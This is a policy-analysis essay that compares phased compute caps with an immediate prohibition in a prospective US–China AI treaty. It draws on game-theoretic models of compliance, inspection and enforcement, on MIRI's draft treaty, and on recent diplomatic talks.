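An immediate prohibition fails once the adjustment cost is included. Complying is worth 1.5 in total, because adjustment uses up the first period's payoff of 1 and the later periods are worth 1.5. Refusing to adjust yields 2 at once. If the parties instead adopt 0.6 of full restraint in the first period and full restraint from the second, complying is worth 1.26 at the start, compared with 1.2 for refusing. In the second period, complying is worth 2.1 and cheating only 1.4, because a party that cheats incurs the adjustment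 cost of undoing the restraint it has already adopted.

Steps can outperform prohibition even when restraint is reversible, if reversing it is expensive enough. The advantage disappears as adjustment costs fall. At a cost of 0.5, complying with an immediate prohibition is already worth as much as cheating. Furusawa and Lai likewise find that compensating workers who relocate speeds up the path. Governments might therefore be able to shorten an AI schedule by helping companies pay their adjustment costs, though nobody has measured how large those costs would be.

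### Building inspection before the pause

Plan A, the most ambitious AI proposal considered here, uses its early years mainly to build inspection. It appears in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released in July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

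The two governments reach their agreement in 2029. AI continues to advance rapidly in the early 2030s, while both countries count chips and let auditors into the sites that house them. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the scenario, gives a target of tracking 98.5% of chips and allows one to two years to develop the verification technology. From 2035 to 2040, the countries pause development at models comparable to human geniuses and study how to keep AI under control.

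This timetable does not depend on learning whether the other government is sincere. If the audits work, a government that complies early so it can cheat later gains little, because inspectors would still catch it during the pause. The limit on capabilities comes all at once, as a full stop after several years of preparation. Plan A therefore supports phasing in inspection, but not necessarily phasing in the cap. Waiting also means that AI will be more capable when the pause begins, which would probably make a lead more valuable to any cheat. Plan A rejects a permanent pause, partly because it expects one to collapse.

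*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, takes a more incremental approach for American companies. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI systems, without necessarily stopping it. One proposed tool is an allocation floor, a rule that a company must devote a minimum share of its compute to a named use. The floor for published safety research would start at about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow even if companies effectively used all of it to make their models more capable. Auditors would adjust the publication rules until the research seemed useful for safety without speeding up capabilities too much. The government would then raise the floor to perhaps 25%.

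Here the small first step tests whether the rule works rather than whether the partner can be trusted, so a company cannot defeat the step's purpose merely by waiting. But if dangerous capabilities seem close, the authors would instead start with a temporary pause until rules that let training resume are ready. If the danger seemed far enough away, they would consider going straight to allocation floors. They also suggest that companies could reduce risk step by step once they all trusted the same risk assessments, but call this "very fragile" because one defection could send everyone back to racing.

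### Longer gaps between releases

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes lengthening the gap between releases in two-week steps, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Companies could begin this schedule without waiting for a government. They would use the extra time for outside safety tests and publish summaries of the risks. The post cites the START arms treaties as a precedent for phased limits.

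It also argues that Chinese companies might accept a delay of a few weeks. They are already some months behind, so the delay would make little difference to them, and slower American progress might help them catch up.

The rule is easy to monitor because anyone can check when a company releases a model, but it is a weaker test of intentions. According to the post, frontier releases usually come four to six weeks apart, so minimum gaps of two and then four weeks would require hardly any change, and faithful companies and cheats would both comply. The later steps are also large by the standard of the patient-cheat example. Moving from ten weeks to twelve lengthens the gap by a fifth, which gives a cheat reason to wait. A company could also train a much stronger model in private while observing every release date.

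### Speed limits for learning about danger

Another reason for going slowly is that nobody yet knows how dangerous the technology is. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator and a firm that learn about the danger by developing the technology further and by waiting. Further development is risky because it can't be undone, but waiting delays benefits that people want soon. Going slowly now keeps open the option of stopping later if the evidence turns out to be bad.

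The paper recommends adaptive speed limits, which restrict the pace of development and can change over time. It proves they are robust to the regulator's uncertainty about how the firm learns and what it wants. They are also the only robust rule that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would still want to follow it later. This argument is about learning how dangerous a technology is. It doesn't address compliance, because the model has a regulator that can set limits for a firm, whereas rival states would have to keep such limits without one.

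## The case for prohibition at once

A regulator that goes slowly in order to learn must still be able to stop once it discovers a danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, doubts that governments would get that chance with superintelligence. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop large training runs on the day the treaty takes effect. *Taking control* (2023) had already recommended the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP as a global limit, describing it as around the size of ChatGPT.

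### What the draft stops on the first day

From the first day, nobody in a member country may carry out a new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies may keep using models they trained earlier, but any further training of those models must stay below 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must disclose its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach that threshold.

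The draft also restricts research into better AI chips, training outside monitored sites, and training methods that need much less compute. A cap on compute would not restrict much of this work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations, counted how many used less compute than various caps would allow, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the research ban is less definite than the training cap on the first day, because a new technical body must still decide which projects to forbid and which only to monitor.

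Scher and colleagues propose registering chips in phases, with inspectors reaching the largest clusters first. They measure clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power.

| Smallest cluster covered | Deadline for registration | Time it would need for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
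| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines roughly match the time the smallest cluster in each group would need to reach the cap. Larger clusters in the same group have more time to cheat. One with 5,000 H100-equivalents would have until Day 10 to register but could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days. The timetable comes from an appendix, and the treaty text is stricter, allowing 120 days for every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

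Under the draft, chip factories must stop making AI chips wherever inspectors cannot yet track the output, and owners must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Other chips can keep running existing models, and other factories can keep producing. The coalition's council can limit annual production but doesn't have to. The prohibition therefore applies to certain uses of compute, while the amount of installed compute can keep growing.

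If one country broke such a ban, others could respond by resuming training, but the draft gives them no lawful way to do so quickly. A country that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters. Instead of mutual retaliation, MIRI's *Summary* lists sanctions and, if other methods fail, narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

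The route to the treaty could be gradual. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China first exchange information, then notify each other of major training runs, then test inspection methods. The ban takes effect only in the fourth stage. In a post about countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI does recommend such a phased rollout, partly to build trust.

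### Why the authors would not tighten the cap later

The main reason to prohibit at once is that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. If a training run produces a model capable of causing a catastrophe, lowering the cap afterwards does not remove that model. Governments would then have to control how people use it as well as what developers train next. Scher and colleagues expect controlling use to be much harder than controlling training, because inspectors can more easily detect the training of a new model than the use of an existing one for dangerous research.

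They also expect delay to make inspection harder. Chips would spread to more places, and governments that came to see AI as a strategic asset might build secret facilities. They acknowledge that even staged registration has this weakness, because it gives states time to hide chips.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), however, show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that competitors may slow down, or "pace", without a ban. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, a disaster that harms both becomes possible, and it becomes more likely the further past the threshold the firm goes. If the risk of disaster, the pace of safety progress and the firms' running payoffs are high enough, pacing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend only on the current state. At intermediate values racing is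 also an equilibrium, and at low values it is the only one. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time. A treaty schedule based on this model would need an estimate of where the safety threshold lies, and MIRI argues that nobody has one.

How much danger a phase-in adds depends on its first limit. If that limit is above the largest training run so far, developers can lawfully train at scales nobody has tried. If it is at or below that level, the remaining danger comes mainly from better methods and from further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery during a phase-in would cancel most of a tenfold cut in the cap. The argument from ignorance is therefore strong against a schedule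 that starts with a high limit and leaves research unrestricted, and weaker against one that begins by stopping growth in both training scale and research.

### One line or several

With a numerical cap, the parties don't have to argue about how dangerous a particular model is. The draft cites the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But a stepwise limit also sets a number for every date, so the advantage of a single line is smaller than it first appears.

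In the invented schedule from the first section, the cap falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 January 2029. Suppose inspectors find a model in March 2029 that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. They have to establish whether the developer trained it before or after the cap fell. Under an immediate prohibition, they would face this question only for models that might predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Inspectors could list such models once, whereas a stepwise limit would require a new list at every step.

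A single limit may also help the parties coordinate. Each needs some reason to expect the other to stop, and that expectation is easier to form around one date and one number than around a series of dates and numbers.

But a fixed limit may end up in the wrong place, partly because better training methods weaken it. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, proposes an adaptive threshold that would keep permitted AI far enough from gravely dangerous capabilities that even a skilled, well-funded team would need some minimum time to reach them. Such a threshold follows the danger more closely but requires the parties to judge capabilities, which gives them more to dispute. As a compromise, the MIRI draft sets its caps in FLOP but lets the head of the technical body change them immediately in an emergency.

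Such changes can reopen bargaining under either plan. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council decides by consensus and at first includes only the United States and China, so either country could block a permanent tightening.

The most important rule in a stepwise limit is what happens if the parties fail to agree on the next step. If a treaty has two later steps, and each needs a separate vote with an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that both take effect is 64%. If the parties write the steps into the original treaty, the steps take effect unless both parties agree to stop them. A government that regrets the bargain can still threaten to leave, but it cannot block a step just by withholding its vote. Fear of renewed bargaining is therefore a reason to settle the whole schedule at the start, but only a weak reason to impose every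 limit at once.

### The rush before a cap

A cap announced in advance also gives developers time to add compute before it takes effect. If installed compute doubled every six months, for example, and the cap took effect two years after its announcement, the stock would grow sixteenfold in between. A training run that would have occupied every chip for 160 days at the time of the announcement would then take ten days, leaving rivals less time to respond to a breach.

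This 16-fold growth would happen even if companies didn't buy faster in response to the announcement. If they did, and the stock doubled every five months, it would grow about 28-fold.

Economists have debated a similar effect in climate policy. Sinn (2009) argues in *The Green Paradox* that a policy that will tighten over the coming decades lowers the future price of oil and gas more than the current price. Owners then gain less by leaving fuel in the ground, so they extract it sooner and climate change speeds up. Sinn compares such a policy to an announced expropriation.

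The closest equivalent in AI is the right to train a large model. Under the hypothetical schedule, a developer that planned a run of 10²⁶ FLOP for 2029 would have to bring it forward to 2028 or give it up. If the rules let the developer keep selling the model afterwards, as the MIRI draft does for models that predate the ban, the early run would be especially valuable, because competitors could no longer train a model that large.

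The comparison works less well for chips. Oil owners already have their oil, but an AI company has to buy chips that last several years. If it expects a cap to leave those chips mostly idle after two years, it may buy fewer. It would buy more if it could still use them to serve customers, if its government wanted a reserve for a breakout, or if later quotas depended on how many chips each party owned on a certain date. Negotiators can avoid that last incentive by basing quotas on a date that has already passed.

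The green paradox itself is disputed. *Fossil Fuel Extraction and Climate Policy* finds that the result in Sinn's basic model requires a fixed stock of fuel and no substitute technology. The stock of compute is not fixed, because factories keep adding to it. Cairns (2014) argues that the theory neglects sunk investments and limits on production, which make it difficult to increase oil output quickly. Chip production has similar limits. According to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, so a sudden wave of orders would soon exceed factory capacity. A rush to train models would face fewer obstacles, because a company can move chips it already owns from serving customers to training.

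Companies could also rush to add compute before an immediate prohibition, because governments have to negotiate it first. If talks took two years and became public at the start, companies would have as much warning as under a two-year phase-in, and at the assumed rate installed compute would again grow 16-fold. The early stages in the MIRI scenario contain no cap, so they allow this growth.

### What a freeze would change

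Governments could stop the growth by freezing installed compute when they announce the schedule, or even when they begin talks. Owners could replace broken chips with equivalent ones but not add to their total. In the example, the stock would still be 1 after two years instead of 16.

*Is there a Green Paradox?* (2010) argues that a carbon tax that rises fast enough may increase near-term emissions compared with no tax, but that a sufficiently high tax today reduces them whatever people expect of future rates. Likewise, a strict rule now prevents a rush to build and deploy AI, even if companies doubt that the later steps will come.

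The next table applies the 16-fold assumption to four versions of the rules, over the first two years.

| Rule | Largest lawful new run | Installed compute after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise cap, no freeze | 10²⁶ FLOP, then 10²⁵ | 16 |
| Stepwise cap with freeze | 10²⁶ FLOP, then 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Immediate cap, no limit on chip production | 10²⁴ FLOP | Up to 16 |
| Immediate cap, production only for replacement | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 |

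The third row describes the MIRI draft if inspectors can track chip production and the council does not limit it. The draft's cap stops large training runs at once, but a country that later broke the treaty could have sixteen times as many chips. On this measure, a stepwise cap with a freeze leaves less capacity for a breakout than an immediate prohibition without a freeze.

A freeze does not stop developers from moving existing chips into training before the cap falls. To prevent that, governments would also have to limit how much training each developer may do until then. A freeze is also an immediate prohibition on growth, so it has some of the same drawbacks. Companies would have to cancel chip orders, and inspectors would need a reliable count from the first day. A country with fewer chips than another might also refuse a freeze because it would preserve the gap between them.

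### The price of stopping at once

Under an immediate prohibition, the largest sacrifice comes at the start. In the adjustment-cost example in the previous section, this made immediate prohibition fail where a two-step schedule held. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft would impose costs on industry and financial markets and would give up the American lead. They reduce the loss by letting companies keep their chips and existing models, and by allowing exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

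Fewer countries may sign an agreement that requires a larger sacrifice. The draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. MIRI adds that companies outside the agreement could undercut companies in member countries, which would give the companies in member countries a reason to lobby against joining. Small countries might also hesitate over the expense of monitoring. MIRI would offer members access to shared compute and deny chips to outsiders. Denying chips is credible because so few companies make them, but it depends on those companies' host countries joining early.

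Suppose, for illustration, that an unrestrained race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a two-year phase-in carries 4%, and an immediate prohibition carries none. If governments have a 50% chance of agreeing on the phase-in, and the race continues if they fail, pursuing it carries a total risk of 12%. Pursuing prohibition carries the same risk if its chance of agreement is 40%, and less risk if the chance is higher. If the phase-in carried a 10% risk, prohibition would need only a 25% chance of agreement to match it. Advocates of the two plans can therefore agree about the politics but still disagree because they estimate the risk of the next two years differently. The calculation assumes that either agreement would hold once signed.

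An immediate ban also needs inspectors whom nobody has yet trained or tested. Until they can verify what chips are doing, the MIRI draft requires owners to switch those chips off. This protects the ban if inspection is weak, but it makes the first day more disruptive, since companies might have to stop serving customers as well as training. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring devices built into chips, secure enough to deter a capable state, would take another two to five years to develop, so inspectors would have to be on site until then. The draft calls for governments to install cameras, train staff and locate large clusters before the treaty takes effect, much as Plan A sets up inspection before its pause. *Taking control* likewise recommends that governments build the institutions for a cap first if they cannot impose it at once.

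### When a prohibition should end

The draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after years of success in making AI systems reliably pursue human aims, and after experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, but they leave the details open. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds none that specifies when it will have achieved its purpose and should end. The treaties mostly deal with states that want to leave before then.

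Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and so to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. A signatory that keeps too little sovereignty is more likely to break the agreement. A vague exit could therefore weaken compliance. A government that cannot tell what would end the ban may treat it as permanent, and then has less reason to wait for a lawful end once it no longer believes in the danger.

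A fixed expiry date is clear, but developers who expect the ban to lapse can spend its last months preparing for larger runs, as Finke points out. The end of a prohibition can therefore produce a rush, just as its announcement can. A known last period also encourages the backward induction described in the first section.

Finke recommends a fixed period followed by conditions set by a new organisation, which would be founded at the start of the period. The cap would then rise in steps as developers and governments met the conditions. The parties would know how long the first period lasts but not when the restrictions would end, so they could not reason backwards from a known last round. But they would also sign before knowing the conditions, so some of the original vagueness would remain.

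Finke would let a state leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and the notice period would let the signatories respond if an outside country began to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice and the surrender of large clusters, which protects the remaining members better against a country that leaves openly. However, these terms also give a government that wants to resume training a reason to do so in secret, because it would lose its chips if it announced its departure.

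## The case that neither holds without monitoring and penalties

A government that secretly resumes training is betting that its rivals will notice too late. In most of the models so far, the only deterrent is the prospect of rivals ending their own restraint in response. Sceptics of both plans doubt that this is enough, because AI rivalry may be too much like a single-round game. If a breach gave one country a decisive lead, its rivals would gain little by resuming the race.

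Some older arms agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website. An AI race that could give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds in a formal model that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

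### When a breach can win outright

To add a decisive lead to the restraint game, suppose a breach wins with probability q, and winning has a present value of W to the party that breaches. If the breach doesn't win, both parties abandon restraint permanently and get 0 from then on. A breach is then worth 2 + qW. At a discount factor of 0.9, complying is worth 10, so compliance fails once qW exceeds 8.

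If a party has a 10% chance of success, it breaks the agreement when winning is worth more than 80 times one period of mutual restraint. Because later periods count for less, that is eight times the value of keeping the agreement forever. With a 50% chance, winning has to be worth only 16 times one period. Nobody has measured the chance of success or the value of winning for a real government. A government that sees AI as the key to lasting military dominance might value winning at far more than 80 periods, while one that expects to lose control of the AI might give it a negative value.

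Patience protects the agreement less than in the original game, because a patient party also cares more about the long-run rewards of winning. Suppose winning brings a fixed benefit in every later period. With a 10% chance of winning and a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement fails if that benefit exceeds about 8.9. If the benefit exceeds 10, the agreement fails however patient the parties are.

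A phase-in barely changes the result. If the parties restrain themselves halfway for one period and fully from then on, the agreement holds as long as qW is no more than 8.5 in the first period and 8 afterwards. A limit that stays at half restraint for good holds only up to 4, because the parties have less future cooperation to lose. This permanent half limit is therefore safer than a prohibition only if it cuts a cheat's chance of winning by more than half. It might, since rivals that are still developing AI would be harder to outrun than rivals that have stopped.

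### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, also considers the danger that racing creates for everyone. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In its model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk, and exactly one of them develops AGI first.

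The first country gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable. The table gives a country's expected payoff for invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, which make the gain 16.

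| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 66 | 51 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 34 | 19 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 35 |

Even when c is 25, a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 35 by accelerating too and only 19 by holding back. This is because the model assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger the first creates. The model also assumes that both governments make the same estimate of the danger. If one put c at 10 and the other at 25, the first would accelerate, and the second would expect this and accelerate too.

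Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Until then, both collect returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose each gets 3 if both are cautious and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 4 and its rival gets 1. With c = 10, both would still accelerate if each had to choose one pace for the whole game. The threat of permanent retaliation can keep them cautious, but only if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 62%, or about 23% if c = 2.

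In this model, retaliation deters cheating only while AGI seems far away. Abraham and colleagues hold the chance of its arrival constant, but note that it may change as knowledge accumulates. If the chance rises and both governments can foresee the round in which their agreement will fail, then by backward induction the agreement fails from the start.

The model has only two speeds, and AGI eventually arrives whatever the countries do, so it is a better guide to agreements on pacing than to a prohibition. An effective cap would presumably make AGI less likely to arrive in any given round, which would make cooperation easier to sustain. But countries can punish cheating only if they can detect it, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that even well-aligned incentives will not produce cooperation unless the two countries can verify each other's conduct.

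### How much detection and how large a penalty

The simplest enforcement model compares the gain from a breach with the expected penalty. If g is the gain, d the chance of detection and L the penalty, a breach brings no net expected gain when d × L ≥ g. The penalty may include sanctions and the loss of future cooperation.

In the restraint game at a discount factor of 0.9, a party that cheats for one period gains 1. If the other party notices, the cheater loses later cooperation worth 9, so a one-in-nine chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. That chance must be much higher if cheating could bring a large lead.

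Whether a mild cap or a ban is easier to enforce depends on how the gain and the chance of detection change with the size of the breach. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁶. Inspectors already expect to see large runs, so they may miss the excess. Now suppose another developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP under a ban on runs above 10²⁴. It gains much more than the first developer because its rivals have stopped, but its run should stand out. The gains and chances in the table are invented.

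| | Small breach of the mild cap | Large breach of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1 | 12 |
| Chance of detection | 10% | 80% |
| Penalty needed if the cheat keeps its gain | 10 | 15 |
| Penalty needed if detection comes in time to stop the run | 9 | 3 |

If the cheating party keeps its gain, losing future cooperation worth 9 is not enough to deter a breach of either the mild cap or the ban. Sanctions would have to add at least 1 for the mild cap and 6 for the ban. Better monitoring could remove the need for sanctions under the mild cap, because raising detection from 10% to 20% cuts the necessary penalty to 5, which is less than the 9 already at stake. The ban would still need sanctions, because even certain detection would leave the necessary penalty at 12.

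The comparison reverses if inspectors discover the run before it finishes, because the cheater then loses the gain as well. A penalty of 9 is then more than enough to deter cheating on the ban but only just enough for the mild cap. A ban therefore depends more than a mild cap on how quickly inspectors detect cheating, and *Agreements Have a Clock* includes this speed in its minimum level of monitoring. Enforcement also has to cover other cases, because a cheater can break a ban slightly or exceed a mild cap by a huge amount.

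A penalty deters only if other governments are willing to impose it. NIPP (2026), an occasional paper from an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If governments punished only half of the large breaches they detected, the penalty needed to protect the ban would double from 15 to 30. However, an article in War on the Rocks argues that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

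### When inspectors cannot look everywhere

Inspectors have limited time, so a party may guess when they will stay away. In an inspection game, the inspector decides whether to inspect and the other party decides whether to breach, each without knowing the other's choice. Suppose an inspection always discovers and stops a breach. A party that would gain 1 from an undetected breach and face a penalty of 9 if caught is indifferent between breaching and complying when the inspector comes 10% of the time. With a gain of 12 and the same penalty, that rate rises to about 57%.

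If the inspector cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance, the inspector randomly chooses when to inspect and the other party randomly chooses when to breach. Breaches are just frequent enough to make inspection worthwhile. If an inspection costs 0.5 and catching a breach is worth 10 to the inspector, the other party breaches 5% of the time. Raising the penalty to 19 halves the inspection rate but leaves the breach rate at 5%, because the inspector responds by inspecting less. At the original penalty, the breaches stop if the inspector can publicly commit to a rate slightly above 10%. A treaty can provide this commitment by fixing a minimum number of inspections, though the number would have to rise with the value of a breach to the party committing it.

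Inspectors can also use a party's record to decide how closely to inspect it. The economist Winston Harrington, in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988), asked why many firms obeyed pollution rules even though regulators seldom inspected them and rarely imposed large fines. In his model, regulators inspect one group of firms lightly and another closely. A firm caught in violation moves to the closely inspected group and can return by passing an inspection.

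For example, suppose a firm saves 2 per period by violating the rules, and the fine is 3. Regulators inspect 10% of firms in the first group and 60% in the second. Even in the second group, the expected fine is only 1.8, so a firm that considers only one period would violate the rules. But with a discount factor of 0.9, a firm in the second group complies, because passing an inspection returns it to the first.

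Once back in the first group, the firm violates again, and over time it complies in only about one period in seven. That may be worthwhile for river pollution, where every period of compliance reduces the harm. It would be a poor result for AI if a single breach could produce a decisive lead. The method would work better if closer inspection were a burden, because fear of it could then deter the first violation. Governments may well find inspection burdensome when inspectors want access to sensitive computing sites.

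### What inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the information that monitoring reveals. A state can usually prove that it is complying by giving inspectors enough access, but the inspectors may also learn where its weapons are, how good they are or how to attack them. An agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting side an advantage it would rather exploit than keep the agreement.

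In their basic model, one state may arm in secret and the other may detect it. For an agreement that relies on the second state's own intelligence, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(R − P) − k.

λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the agreement saves the two states compared with a breakdown. R is the arming state's payoff once it has the weapons, P is its payoff after a breakdown, and k is the cost of one period of arming. The left side is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheating state loses it. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

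An arms limit needs closer monitoring the faster a state could arm in secret and the more the weapons would change the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon matters less when everyone has many. This supports phasing in an AI cap, because one secret model probably changes little while all parties may still train strong models. A prohibition needs its most intrusive inspections on the first day, while a stepwise limit does not need them until later.

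Coe and Vaynman also weaken the argument about a decisive lead. They conclude that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always make an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a breach would start the same race that would have happened without an agreement, and neither side would have a head start. On this view, a breakout is so dangerous because it begins in secret.

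Governments have rarely been able to inspect so closely. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use them to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but inspectors could never prove this, and the doubt contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which governments could count through spying.

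Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a capability has close civilian equivalents, and riskier when other secrets sit at the same site. Both conditions apply to AI, since a data centre may hold military work, customers' data and valuable models on similar chips. Inspectors who have to establish what those chips are doing could learn a great deal, unless technical methods can confirm the chips' use without exposing the work itself. Inspectors who only counted chips would learn less but could not detect a forbidden training run.

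Inspections also show each side how far ahead it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this can reduce or increase the danger. States compete less when they discover a wide gap, but a narrow gap may encourage both to race.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Some agreements may need less inspection because the weaker party gains something from keeping them. In the preliminary working paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the country ahead in AI share some of its discoveries with the country behind, which would in return give up pursuing the most powerful kind of AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which shares knowledge about civilian nuclear power and checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them.

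In the model, research brings useful discoveries but sometimes causes accidents that harm both countries. A future breakthrough will end the race, but neither country knows how close it is. Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard starts research or the leader stops sharing, both return to racing.

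Agreement often requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win, while a leader that is far ahead has little reason to make concessions in return for the laggard's restraint. In one case that Stafford and Trager calculate, both countries accept the agreement only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. Higher stakes can make agreement easier, because a leader with more to lose will make concessions to get a weaker rival out of the race.

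Money would be easier to transfer than knowledge, but it can undermine the agreement. The laggard falls further behind while it accepts payments, so the leader may eventually stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard foresees this and resumes research earlier, and the leader foresees that in turn. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race.

The agreement can sometimes hold even if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard has less reason to cheat if the breakthrough is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely to be frequent or severe. Neither condition would reassure a government that expects a decisive lead within a few years.

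Stafford and Trager compare their proposal with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should prohibit the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without. The final text of 1968 added promises of help with peaceful nuclear technology. The effect on proliferation is hard to isolate. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, but one of them also finds that signing the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

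Applied to AI, the bargain bars the laggard from the most powerful research but lets the leader continue. This reduces the pressure to hurry but does not limit how capable the leader's AI becomes. The bargain is therefore an alternative to both a stepwise limit and a general prohibition, though governments could offer to share discoveries as an inducement to accept either. American policy is currently moving in the opposite direction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff.

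### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents, but they had not committed to slowing development. After a September summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI. Both governments said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). It was unclear which incidents the warning channel would cover or what each side would have to report, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

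Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent had added in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that official statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

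Bessent said Trump and President Xi Jinping reached their understanding about keeping people involved in military decisions when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. At a regional summit in the same city, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". China wants a larger part in governing AI, but The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes its position as a call for open-source AI, wider access and international cooperation. None of that is a call for slower development.

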